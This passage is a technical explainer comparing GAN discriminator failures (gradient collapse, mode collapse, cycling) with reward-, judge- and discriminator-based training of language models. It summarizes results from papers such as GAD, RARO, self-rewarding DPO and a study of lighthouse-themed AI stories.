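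The points x̂ lie at random positions on straight lines between real and generated examples. The penalty is zero where the critic's slope is exactly 1, the slope an optimal critic has along such lines.

To test stability, Gulrajani and colleagues picked 200 network designs at random and trained each one twice, once with the standard GAN loss and once with the gradient penalty. They measured success by the Inception score, which is higher when images are recognizable and varied.

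| Inception score above | Only the standard GAN succeeded | Only the gradient penalty succeeded | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 88 | 110 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 147 | 42 | 11 |
| 7 | 1 | 104 | 5 | 90 |

This is strong evidence that the method is less fragile, although the researchers chose the range of designs to show where it works. When both methods trained successfully on the same design, the images were about equally good, so the penalty mainly prevents failed runs.

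Gulrajani and colleagues also trained a generator of 32-character texts, passing its continuous outputs directly to the critic without sampling. Text is an extreme case of non-overlap between real and generated data. With a two-letter alphabet, a real letter is (1, 0) or (0, 1), while a continuous generator might output (0.9, 0.1). An ordinary discriminator could reject every generated text by detecting fractions. A Wasserstein critic can still reward the generator for getting closer to a real letter, because the distance to (1, 0) falls from 0.14 for (0.9, 0.1) to 0.014 for (0.99, 0.01).

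### Spectral normalization

Spectral normalization enforces the Lipschitz constraint through the network's weights. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input, so the layer can't stretch distances at all. *Discriminator optimal transport* (2019) explains that the common activation functions don't stretch distances either, so a whole network of normalized layers can't. Without normalization, ten layers that each stretch distances by up to a factor of 3 could together stretch them by a factor of 59,049.

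Spectral normalization takes little compute. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) estimates the singular value by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. According to the review *Deep Generative Modelling* (2021), one multiplication step per training update is enough because the weights change so little between updates. The review also reports that spectral normalization greatly improves image quality with many losses and reduces the number of discriminator updates needed.

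A 1-Lipschitz constraint works with ordinary discriminators because it limits their confidence. If a real and a generated example are a distance of 1 apart, their log-odds can differ by at most 1. The discriminator could score them 0.62 and 0.38, for example, but not 0.999 and 0.001.

### How the problem changes under policy gradients

These remedies all repair the slope of the discriminator's score. A policy gradient never uses that slope, so a flat discriminator does no harm in itself. Training does need the generator's own outputs to get different scores, and the differences to be informative.

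Arjovsky and Bottou's theorems don't carry over directly either. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so its outputs always overlap with human text, though the overlap can be tiny. If a typical generated text is a thousand times as common in the generator's output as in the data, the best discriminator scores it about 0.001.

Suppose a discriminator scores two answers to the same question at 0.001 and 0.003. REINFORCE with the average score as a baseline gives them advantages of −0.001 and 0.001, so the model barely changes. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.001, so the advantages become −1 and 1.

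| Scores of the two answers | Advantages with a baseline only | Advantages under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | −0.3 and 0.3 | −1 and 1 |
| 0.001 and 0.003 | −0.001 and 0.001 | −1 and 1 |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Standardizing the scores of two answers preserves which one scored higher but not by how much (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026), and equal scores still give no signal.

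Stretching small differences between scores can be right. If the discriminator is optimal, the ratio of data probability to generator probability is three times as high at a score of 0.003 as at 0.001, the same factor as between 0.75 and 0.5. GRPO can recover this information, while plain REINFORCE would make almost no use of it. This only works if the discriminator is still accurate when its scores are that close to zero.

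GRPO amplifies noise when the referee's errors are larger than the difference between the true scores. Suppose two answers have true scores of 0.001 and 0.003, but the referee adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. It then puts the answers in the wrong order 44% of the time, and GRPO still gives them advantages of −1 and 1. If GRPO only subtracted the mean score, the typical advantage would be about 0.006, compared with 0.3 for a clearly different pair. Because it also divides by the standard deviation, both pairs have equal influence on training.

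Several recent papers describe this effect. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) traces the random error to language-model judges that give the same answer different scores when its presentation changes. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower limit inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that skipping the division by the standard deviation improved results when a reward model gave fine-grained but noisy scores. Skipping it made little difference on math problems with right-or-wrong rewards, where the scores contain no noise to amplify.

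*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from training language models to recommend items. The reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item. If one list in a group of eight contains an item named by one person out of 40, and the other seven contain no items that anyone named, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that list an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the item. One model trained this way diverged after about 850 steps. Another model, trained with a control on length, did as well as one trained on 0-or-1 rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation helped it. The paper therefore describes the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

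Removing the division only partly solves the problem, because most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients. If every group has tiny differences in score, Adam will enlarge the resulting updates anyway. Removing the division can keep the effect of noisy groups small relative to that of informative ones only if the training data includes both.

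### Generative adversarial distillation

Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran the clearest test of an overly strong discriminator with modern language models. They trained a discriminator to tell a small student model's answers from those of its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), is for cases where only the teacher's text is available, so the student can't learn from the teacher's probabilities as it does in ordinary on-policy distillation.

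The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives one score for a whole answer. It compares the student's answer y_s with the teacher's answer y_t to the same prompt, and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_t) - D(y_s)\big)$$

where σ is the function that converts log-odds into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, which is also common for reward models. If the teacher's answer scores 3 and the student's scores 1, the discriminator is 88% confident that the teacher's answer is the teacher's. Unlike probabilities, these scores have no upper or lower limit, so a confident discriminator doesn't have to squeeze all of the student's answers close to zero.

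Training used 200,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and went as follows:

1. Warm up for one epoch. The student trains on the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood, and the discriminator trains to score the teacher's answers above the student's.
2. For each prompt, sample eight answers from the student and score them with the discriminator.
3. Update the student by GRPO.
4. Pair each of the eight answers with the teacher's answer and update the discriminator.
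5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for two more epochs.

The comparison method trained only by maximum likelihood on the teacher's answers. GPT-4o graded the results against reference answers it had written itself. These are the scores on 500 held-out prompts, on which GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7:

| Student | Before training | Maximum likelihood | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
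| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also gave every student a higher score than maximum likelihood did on three sets of prompts from other sources. Maximum likelihood sometimes lowered the students' scores on these prompts. On one set, the 14B student's score fell from 49.1 to 48.2 with maximum likelihood but rose to 50.4 with GAD. The student trained with maximum likelihood shared more short word sequences with the teacher but scored lower, which suggests that it had learned the teacher's phrasing more than the qualities that would have raised its score from GPT-4o.

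Answer length is one reason for caution, because language-model judges tend to favor longer answers. On the main test, the 7B student's answers averaged 414 tokens after GAD, compared with 320 after maximum likelihood and 329 for the teacher. However, human raters also preferred GAD, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in nearly every match-up.

### Do the ablations show an overpowering discriminator?

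Chi and colleagues then removed parts of the method or changed the size of the discriminator. The right-hand column shows the average across the three other sets of prompts.

| Student | Version | Main test | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Full GAD, 7B discriminator | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B | No warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7B | No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7B | 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
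| 3B | Full GAD, 3B discriminator | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B | 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 3B | Cross-entropy loss for the discriminator | 47.9 | 46.4 |

The paper attributes the drop without student warm-up to the discriminator overpowering the student, since the discriminator can easily tell an untrained student's responses from GPT-5-Chat's. It also concludes from the results with larger discriminators that the student and discriminator should be evenly matched.

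These results fit that explanation but don't establish it. The differences are small: doubling the size of the 7B student's discriminator lowered the student's score by only 0.3 points on the main test and 0.1 on the other prompts. Chi and colleagues give no error bars or repeated runs. They also picked each run's checkpoint partly by its GPT-4o score, so every number partly reflects luck.

A student that skips warm-up may score lower simply because it misses a round of training on the teacher's answers. Maximum likelihood training alone raised the 7B student's score from 48.7 to 49.2.

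The worst 7B result came from a discriminator that was too weak. It had no warm-up of its own, so it began scoring a trained student before it had learned to recognize the teacher. The student scored about the same as one trained with maximum likelihood alone on the main test, and lower on the other prompts.

A confident discriminator can't shrink the updates in GAD the way it does in an image GAN, because GRPO standardizes the scores. If the 7B discriminator did overpower the 3B student, it probably did so by ranking the student's answers badly. It might, for example, have learned to recognize GPT-5-Chat from a few habits that the student never produces. The student's eight answers to a prompt would then all lack those habits, and the remaining differences in score would be mostly noise. To test this, one could compare human rankings of the eight answers with the rankings from discriminators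 of different sizes. The discriminator's accuracy on teacher–student pairs wouldn't settle the question, because a discriminator can be perfect on those pairs and still rank the student's answers well.

Cross-entropy, the ordinary GAN classification loss, scores each answer separately. Using it lowered the 3B student's score on the main test about as much as using the larger discriminator did. Chi and colleagues credit the Bradley–Terry loss, which compares two answers to the same prompt, with more stable discriminator training. The comparison also removes one source of noise, because the discriminator doesn't have to estimate how GPT-5-Chat would typically answer that prompt.

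### A critic that can only guess

When a GAN succeeds, the discriminator's scores all settle harmlessly at 0.5, but a language model acting as the discriminator can do harm once it can no longer tell answers apart.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) encountered this problem in *Escaping the Verifier*, while training models to reason by learning from expert answers, with no automatic check for correctness. In their method, RARO, one language model acts as both a policy, which reasons and then answers a question, and a critic, which reasons about where an answer came from. In the initial design, the critic saw a single answer and labeled it "expert" or "policy". The policy earned 1 if the critic labeled its answer "expert" and 0 otherwise.

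As the policy approached the expert, the critic could only guess. Each guess was a coin flip that could give one answer a reward of 1 and an equally good answer 0, rather than giving both 0.5. A 0-or-1 reward has its highest variance when it is a coin flip, so the policy received large updates in random directions. By contrast, an overconfident critic that rejects everything stops the policy from learning.

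Cai and colleagues changed the critic's task in two ways. The critic now sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer side by side, without knowing which is which, and it may declare a tie. For math, the rewards were:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

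A critic with an 80% chance of choosing correctly earns 0.8 on average by naming an answer, so it should name one. If its chance is only 50%, it would average 0.5 and does better by declaring a tie. The policy therefore earns 0.6 whenever the critic can't distinguish the answers, instead of a random 0 or 1. Cai and colleagues also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation because they found that dividing introduced bias.

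The method worked well on three tasks:

| Task and model size | Best method without a verifier | RARO | Training with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach 24 from four numbers), 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (general math), 7B | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the human poem, 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

GPT-5 judged the poems, so the poetry result is less certain than the other two.

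Removing parts of the method lowered the accuracy of the 1.5B model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees a single answer | 36.9% |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning first | 35.9% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points from the choice of test questions, so the 2.7-point drop from removing ties could be chance. The training curves are more informative. The policy's reward varied much more from step to step with the single-answer critic than with the full method. In the full method, the critic learned to call a tie in about 70% of cases after around 150 steps and stayed near that rate, so the policy learned mainly from the other 30%.

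A critic can also declare too many ties. When the critic had to give its verdict without reasoning, it ended up declaring a tie every time. The policy then received the same reward of 0.6 for every answer, so it learned nothing. A critic without its replay buffer, a store of earlier answers, eventually declared only ties too. Allowing ties helps only if the critic can still identify the cases where one answer is better.

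The side-by-side design also gives the critic a reference that most self-play judges lack. On DeepMath, one of the two answers it sees is the expert's, which is always correct. The critic can notice that the two answers match even if it can't solve the problem. A model that judges two of its own answers has no such reference. Allowing ties would reduce the noise from its guesses but wouldn't show which answer was right.

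### When chosen and rejected answers converge

In the self-rewarding loop, a model grades its own answers and trains on pairs of the best and worst. The training signal can fade because the answers themselves become more alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran this loop for four iterations on Llama 3.1 8B. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected answers so that changes in the model's own grading wouldn't affect the measurement. The gap between the scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

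The formula for DPO shows why this could matter. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, each update moves the model in the direction

$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big]$$

where r̂ measures how much more strongly the model prefers y_w to y_l than it did at the start of the iteration. If the two answers are nearly the same, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other almost cancel out. Wang and colleagues proved that the difference in brackets is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' internal representations. The constant depends on the pair, however, so the theorem doesn't say how fast the update shrinks in practice.

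DPO also ignores the size of the gap between grades, so it treats a pair graded 4.7 and 4.6 the same as a pair graded 5 and 1. GRPO similarly gives full weight to tiny differences. As the answers converge, more of DPO's pairs will be ones that the judge may have put in the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues' remedy was to take some of the answers from other versions of the model. Each iteration had these steps:

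1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model grades them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-graded answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
4. If the future model's best answer has a higher grade than the chosen one, it takes its place.
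5. The current model trains on the updated pairs, which gives the model for the next iteration.

Each iteration needs two rounds of training, so the fair comparison is between two iterations of the new method and four of the ordinary loop. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Iterations | Ordinary self-rewarding | Rejected answers from the initial model | Full method |
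|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 11.6% | 19.1% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 19.7% | 29.4% |
| 3 | 17.1% | 27.2% | – |
| 4 | 19.7% | 29.1% | – |

For the same amount of training, using the initial model's rejected answers accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The full method also led by 27.9% to 19.9% on a length-corrected win rate, so longer answers don't explain the improvement. The benefit was largest for Qwen2.5 7B, whose win rate rose from 18.1% to 35.9%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose only from 32.9% to 33.7%.

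The ordinary loop's win rate rose in every iteration while the gap in quality shrank ninefold, although Wang and colleagues describe the loop as collapsing. Its score on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 9.4 to 8.8 in the last iteration, but that is within the margin of error. The shrinking gap therefore slowed learning without stopping it, at least over four iterations. A frozen judge can also halt learning, as in J-Zero, but there the cause is the limit on what the judge can distinguish.

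A stronger judge also helped. Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own grades with those of AutoJ, a separate judge model. The 6-billion-parameter AutoJ gave about the same results as self-grading, but the 13-billion-parameter version gave clearly better results in both the ordinary loop and the new method. In GAD, by contrast, a larger discriminator didn't help. A plausible reason is that AutoJ grades the quality of an answer, so a larger version can make finer distinctions between two answers by the same model. A larger discriminator gets better at detecting who wrote an answer, which may not help it rank answers by the same student.

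Using the initial model's answers as the rejected ones keeps the contrast large, but it also makes the judge's task easier, because the model's new answers become more obviously better as it improves. These pairs teach the model to move further from where it started, but they contain less and less information about which of its current answers is better.

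## Mode collapse under a discriminator and under a judge

A generator with mode collapse produces only a few of the kinds of output it should, though each output may still be excellent. Metz, Poole and colleagues pointed out in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) that dropping modes generally makes a GAN's images look better, because the generator can devote its capacity to the most typical ones.

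Language models trained on a judge's scores also lose diversity, but for a different reason. GANs lose it because training fails to reach the game's optimum, which is as diverse as the data, whereas the optimum under a judge can itself lack diversity.

### One cluster at a time

Metz and colleagues demonstrated mode collapse with points on a plane. The real points came from eight small, round clusters (Gaussians) arranged in a ring, so a good generator should have put an eighth of its points in each. A standard GAN put nearly all its points in one cluster, then moved them to another, and kept going around the ring without settling.

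The formula for the best discriminator explains the movement. If the generator puts all its samples in the first cluster, points there score (1/8)/(1/8 + 1), or 0.11, while points in the other seven clusters score close to 1. The generator gains by moving all its samples to one of those seven, and the discriminator then lowers that cluster's score.

Spreading out over the seven would do no better. Against fixed scores D(x), the generator's average score obeys

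$$\sum_x q(x)\,D(x) \le \max_x D(x)$$

because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Putting everything on the single best-scoring point is therefore always a best reply. Metz and colleagues describe every generator update in a standard GAN as "a partial collapse towards a delta function", meaning a distribution with all its probability at one point.

In theory, the order of moves prevents mode collapse, because in min over G, max over D, the generator moves first and the discriminator responds. A generator that puts everything in one cluster then gets V = −0.39, which is far worse for it than the −1.39 it gets by covering all eight, since it minimizes V. If the discriminator moves first, the generator can put all its output at the best-scoring point. Alternating gradient steps don't enforce either order, and each generator step treats the discriminator as fixed, which rewards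 collapse.

Metz and colleagues' remedy, called unrolling, makes the generator's update account for the response. Before each generator update, the program simulates K further updates of the discriminator's parameters θ_D and computes the generator's loss against the result:

$$f_K(\theta_G,\theta_D) = f\big(\theta_G,\ \theta_D^{K}(\theta_G,\theta_D)\big)$$

The gradient passes back through the simulated updates, so it includes how changing the generator would change the discriminator. Training the discriminator for K real steps wouldn't capture this effect, because the generator's gradient would still treat the discriminator as fixed. With ten simulated steps, the generator's samples quickly spread over the whole ring and stayed there.

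They also tried unrolling on images that each combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. These are the average numbers of combinations that the generator produced:

| Size of the discriminator relative to the generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Unrolling helped, but doubling the size of the discriminator helped more, and no version covered all 1,000.

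### Letting the discriminator see repetition

A discriminator that processes one image at a time can't directly detect repetition. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) explains how this leads to collapse. The discriminator's gradients don't push the generator's outputs apart, so the outputs all move toward whichever point the discriminator currently rates most realistic. Once they coincide, they all receive the same gradient, so gradient descent can't separate them again.

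"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" addressed mode collapse with minibatch discrimination. An extra layer computes how close each example's features are to those of the other examples in the batch, and the discriminator uses this information when it labels the example. It still labels examples individually, but it can easily recognize a realistic face as generated when the batch contains dozens of near-copies.

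*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) reduces mode collapse more simply, by giving the discriminator several examples at once, either all real or all generated, and training it to classify them as a group. Only the discriminator's input layer has to be larger. On a grid of 25 clusters, grouping two examples was enough for the generator to capture all 25.

To see why packing works, suppose that real texts come in ten equally common kinds. One generator never writes two of the kinds and writes the other eight equally often. Another writes all ten, but gives five of them 14% each and the other five 6% each. The best possible discriminator would be right this often:

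| Examples per verdict | Against the generator that misses two kinds | Against the generator with skewed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 62% |
| 5 | 84% | 67% |

A discriminator that sees one example at a time catches the two generators equally easily. With packing, it catches the one that misses whole kinds of examples much more easily, so training penalizes that generator more. Lin, Khetan and colleagues proved a general version of this result.

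Neither method needs anyone to decide how varied the output should be. Batches of real examples provide the standard.

### Why a judge's score ignores frequency

Even without packing, an up-to-date discriminator pushes back against overused outputs. Its best score is p/(p + q), and q, the generator's own frequency, is in the denominator. A judge that grades one answer at a time has no such term. Suppose that answers A and B are equally common in human text, and that a judge gives A eight points out of ten and B seven:

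| Share of A in the generator's output | Discriminator's scores for A and B | Judge's grades for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 and 0.50 | 8 and 7 |
| 80% | 0.38 and 0.71 | 8 and 7 |
| 99% | 0.34 and 0.98 | 8 and 7 |

As the generator writes A more often, the discriminator increasingly favors B, while the judge's grades stay the same. Under the judge, the generator's average grade is highest when it writes only A, by the same inequality as before, and no later update to the judge will move it away from A. A frozen discriminator has the same effect as the judge here, because its scores no longer change with q.

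*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse is a structural consequence of maximizing the average reward, and that the usual explanations, too little exploration or too weak a penalty, are incomplete. Under idealized learning, the ratio of the higher-reward answer's probability to the lower-reward answer's grows exponentially, at a constant rate set by the difference in their rewards, however small that difference is.

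The paper's remedy is to divide each answer's reward by q, the generator's current probability of writing it. If we hold q fixed while taking the gradient, it cancels, as it did when the reward was p/q and the result was maximum likelihood training. Here the optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward, so rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 lead to shares of 53% and 47%. This is dangerous for open-ended text because there are vastly more bad texts than good ones, so even a tiny reward for each bad text could give bad texts most of the probability.

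### The optimum under a KL penalty

Most training on a learned reward also includes the KL penalty. For a single prompt and a reference model π_ref, the generator π maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The penalty does contain the generator's own frequency, so it does push back against overused answers. How hard it pushes depends on β. The optimum has the same form as in Beltran-Velez and colleagues' work on images:

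$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this for the reward, which gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting that into J, the reference model cancels and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. For any two answers a and b,

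$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose that the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge gives them rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. With β = 0.05, the ratio is 1.5 × e², or about 11, so the first answer gets 92%. Other values of β give these shares:

| β | First answer's share, rewards 1.0 and 0.9 | First answer's share, equal rewards |
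|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99.997% | 60% |

The judge scores the second answer only 0.1 lower, but at low β the model almost never writes it. If that difference is a scoring error, the model will almost always write the wrong one.

### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used this formula to argue that the optimum often lacks diversity. Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and at a β of 0.001 nearly all the probability goes to a single solution. When rewards are equal, as they are for all correct answers to a math problem, the optimum keeps the reference model's proportions. A correct but unusual solution then stays unusual even if β is lowered, so training leaves in place any collapse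 the reference model already had.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* also shows that a penalty in the mode-covering direction, KL(π_ref‖π), changes the optimum but doesn't guarantee that it covers every good answer. In the example, the first answer would get 85% of the probability at β = 0.05 and 96% at β = 0.01, which is still lopsided, though less so than before.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that the generator can't collapse. It proves that if the reference model gives every output some probability, the optimal generator does too. The proof is correct, but nonzero probability is a very weak guarantee. At β = 0.01, the second answer has a probability of about one in 33,000, so hardly any user will ever see it.

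GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, which changes the rewards so that the optimum is diverse. It picks a good answer that the reference model writes often, then raises the rewards of the other good answers until all of them have the same probability at the optimum. In the example, the second answer's reward would rise to 1.0 + 0.05 × log(0.6/0.4), or 1.02, and each answer would have a probability of 50%. The researcher has to decide which answers count as good, and the method ignores differences among them. In experiments with language models and a model that designs molecules, the method increased diversity without lowering quality.

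The formula has a further consequence for self-play, where training often runs in rounds and each round takes the previous round's model as its reference. If the judge's scores stay the same and each round reaches its optimum, n rounds multiply the exponent by n:

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,n\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the same as dividing β by n. At β = 0.05, the first answer's share would rise from 92% after one round to 98.8% after two and 99.98% after four. A discriminator's rewards don't compound like this, because they even out as the generator approaches the data.

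Restarting each round from the original model would avoid the compounding. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this was the most robust way to run repeated rounds, though it left less room for optimization. The study measured how far the learned reward departed from a better one, so it only indirectly supports restarting as a way to protect diversity.

### A discriminator that restored diversity in music

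If a judge lacks the frequency term, one can add a discriminator that has it. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, did this with a model that plays chords to a live melody without knowing the next notes. After maximum likelihood training, its chords were varied but often didn't fit. Reinforcement learning, with rewards from learned models of how well chords match a melody, improved the fit, but the model then relied on a few safe chords, even though the reward also penalized playing one chord more than four times in a row.

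The researchers then trained a discriminator to tell the model's chord sequences from those in real songs, and added −log(1 − D) to the reward. With an optimal discriminator, this term equals log(1 + p/q), where p is the sequence's probability in real songs and q is its probability under the model. The term falls toward zero for sequences the model overuses.

They limited the discriminator's training to keep it from overpowering the model. For the first 200 policy updates, they trained it once every five updates. After that, they trained it only when its reward to the model had averaged more than 1.0 over the last three updates. An up-to-date discriminator can't give an average above log 2, or 0.69, so under this rule they trained it only after it had clearly fallen behind. They trained it only 67 times in 1,000 policy updates.

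In the results below, harmony is the share of the time the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct patterns.

| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| PPO without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| PPO with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| GRPO without the discriminator | 0.459 | 16.9 |
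| GRPO with the discriminator | 0.478 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator recovered most of the lost diversity under both algorithms without reducing harmony. Over three PPO runs with different random seeds, diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a gap much larger than the variation between runs. Doubling the discriminator's weight did not increase diversity further and lowered harmony to 0.456.

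Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and rated it higher for speed of adaptation and sense of control than an earlier system trained without a discriminator. One complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". That system had also trained on less data, so the ratings are weaker evidence about the discriminator than the table is.

Wu, Brade and colleagues concluded that a KL penalty wasn't enough in this setting, but they used a β of only 0.001. At that weight, when the model makes a sequence a thousand times more likely than it is under the reference model, the penalty lowers the reward by only 0.007. The discriminator's reward had a weight of 1. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether a heavier KL penalty would have worked.

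If the discriminator's reward were log(p/q), it would act as a KL penalty that pulls the generator toward what musicians wrote. An ordinary KL penalty instead pulls the generator toward another model, and so toward whatever that model already overuses.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Language models show a large loss of diversity when people ask them for stories. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five prompts no more specific than "Write a story". At least one word from a list of 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half featured a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias. More than half of the stories by Anthropic's model were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

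Human writing doesn't explain this. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno then searched the training data of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model, whose data is public. The 11 words were rare in its pre-training text. They were more common in the stories used after pre-training, especially in the later stages:

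| Stage of training | Stories | Share with at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO on preferred and rejected answers | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Even the highest of these shares is far below 88%, so the models aren't just reproducing the proportions in their data.

The formula for the KL-penalized optimum shows how training could amplify a small share this much. If lighthouse stories made up 4% of a reference model's output, a reward advantage of 0.26 at β = 0.05 would raise them to 88%. A grader who reads one lighthouse story has no reason to mark it down, since the repetition only appears across thousands of stories.

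This is only a possible explanation, because Hamilton and Mimno didn't measure how referees scored the stories or how the output changed from stage to stage. They speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and leaves the safe ones. In that case, lighthouse stories would also earn higher rewards, but for being safe rather than for their quality.

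### Are the two kinds of collapse related?

The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* likens the loss of diversity after preference training to mode collapse in other generative models. The opposite view is that the two have little in common except the name. A GAN collapses because an unstable game fails to reach a diverse optimum, and its output keeps moving from one mode to the next. With a fixed reward, collapse is instead the result of successful training, and the model's output stays in the same mode.

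The derivation supports this view as far as the causes go. Better optimization would help a GAN but make a reward-trained model's outputs less varied. Unrolling wouldn't help with a frozen judge, because it works by anticipating the discriminator's updates and a frozen judge doesn't update. Even with a judge that made no mistakes, the optimum would be narrow if one answer were slightly better than the rest and β were small. Users want that for a question with one right answer, but not for stories.

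Retraining the judge doesn't turn it into a discriminator either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) estimated the benefit of refitting a reward model on fresh human feedback k times during training. Under its assumptions, the final true quality rises in proportion to log k, so going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* also found that the gains started leveling off after three rounds. Refitting corrects the reward model's errors, which can restore some diversity if the language model had settled on an answer that people don't like. But people who compare two answers don't know how often the language model writes each one, so their labels won't penalize a good answer for being overused.

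The GAN precedent is still relevant to judges. If a discriminator or a judge gives each output a fixed score, the generator does best by repeating the highest-scoring output. A GAN can avoid this because its discriminator's scores change with the generator's output, and the music experiment shows that the same kind of feedback can work when added to an ordinary reward. But keeping the discriminator up to date doesn't guarantee diversity. Text GANs lost entropy as soon as adversarial training began, despite having the frequency term.

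Packing could carry over as well. A judge could read ten of a model's stories together and grade the set, which would at least let it detect that all ten are about lighthouse keepers. It would be hard to decide how much variety to reward. PacGAN's discriminator learns this from sets of real examples, whereas a judge without human stories for comparison would have to rely on its own estimate of how varied a set should be. If the judge is a copy of the generator, it may well accept ten stories about lighthouse keepers as normal variety.

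## Cycling and forgetting when both models keep changing

On the ring of eight clusters, the GAN's generator kept moving because the discriminator kept learning to reject its current outputs. Two models that train against each other can cycle like this even when every gradient is exact. Neural networks also forget, which lets a generator return to outputs that the discriminator once rejected.

### A game that spirals outwards

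The simplest example is the game f(x, y) = xy. One player controls x and wants f to be low, and the other controls y and wants it to be high. At x = y = 0 neither player can gain by moving alone, so this is the equilibrium. If both take a gradient step of size h at the same time, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + h\,x_t$$
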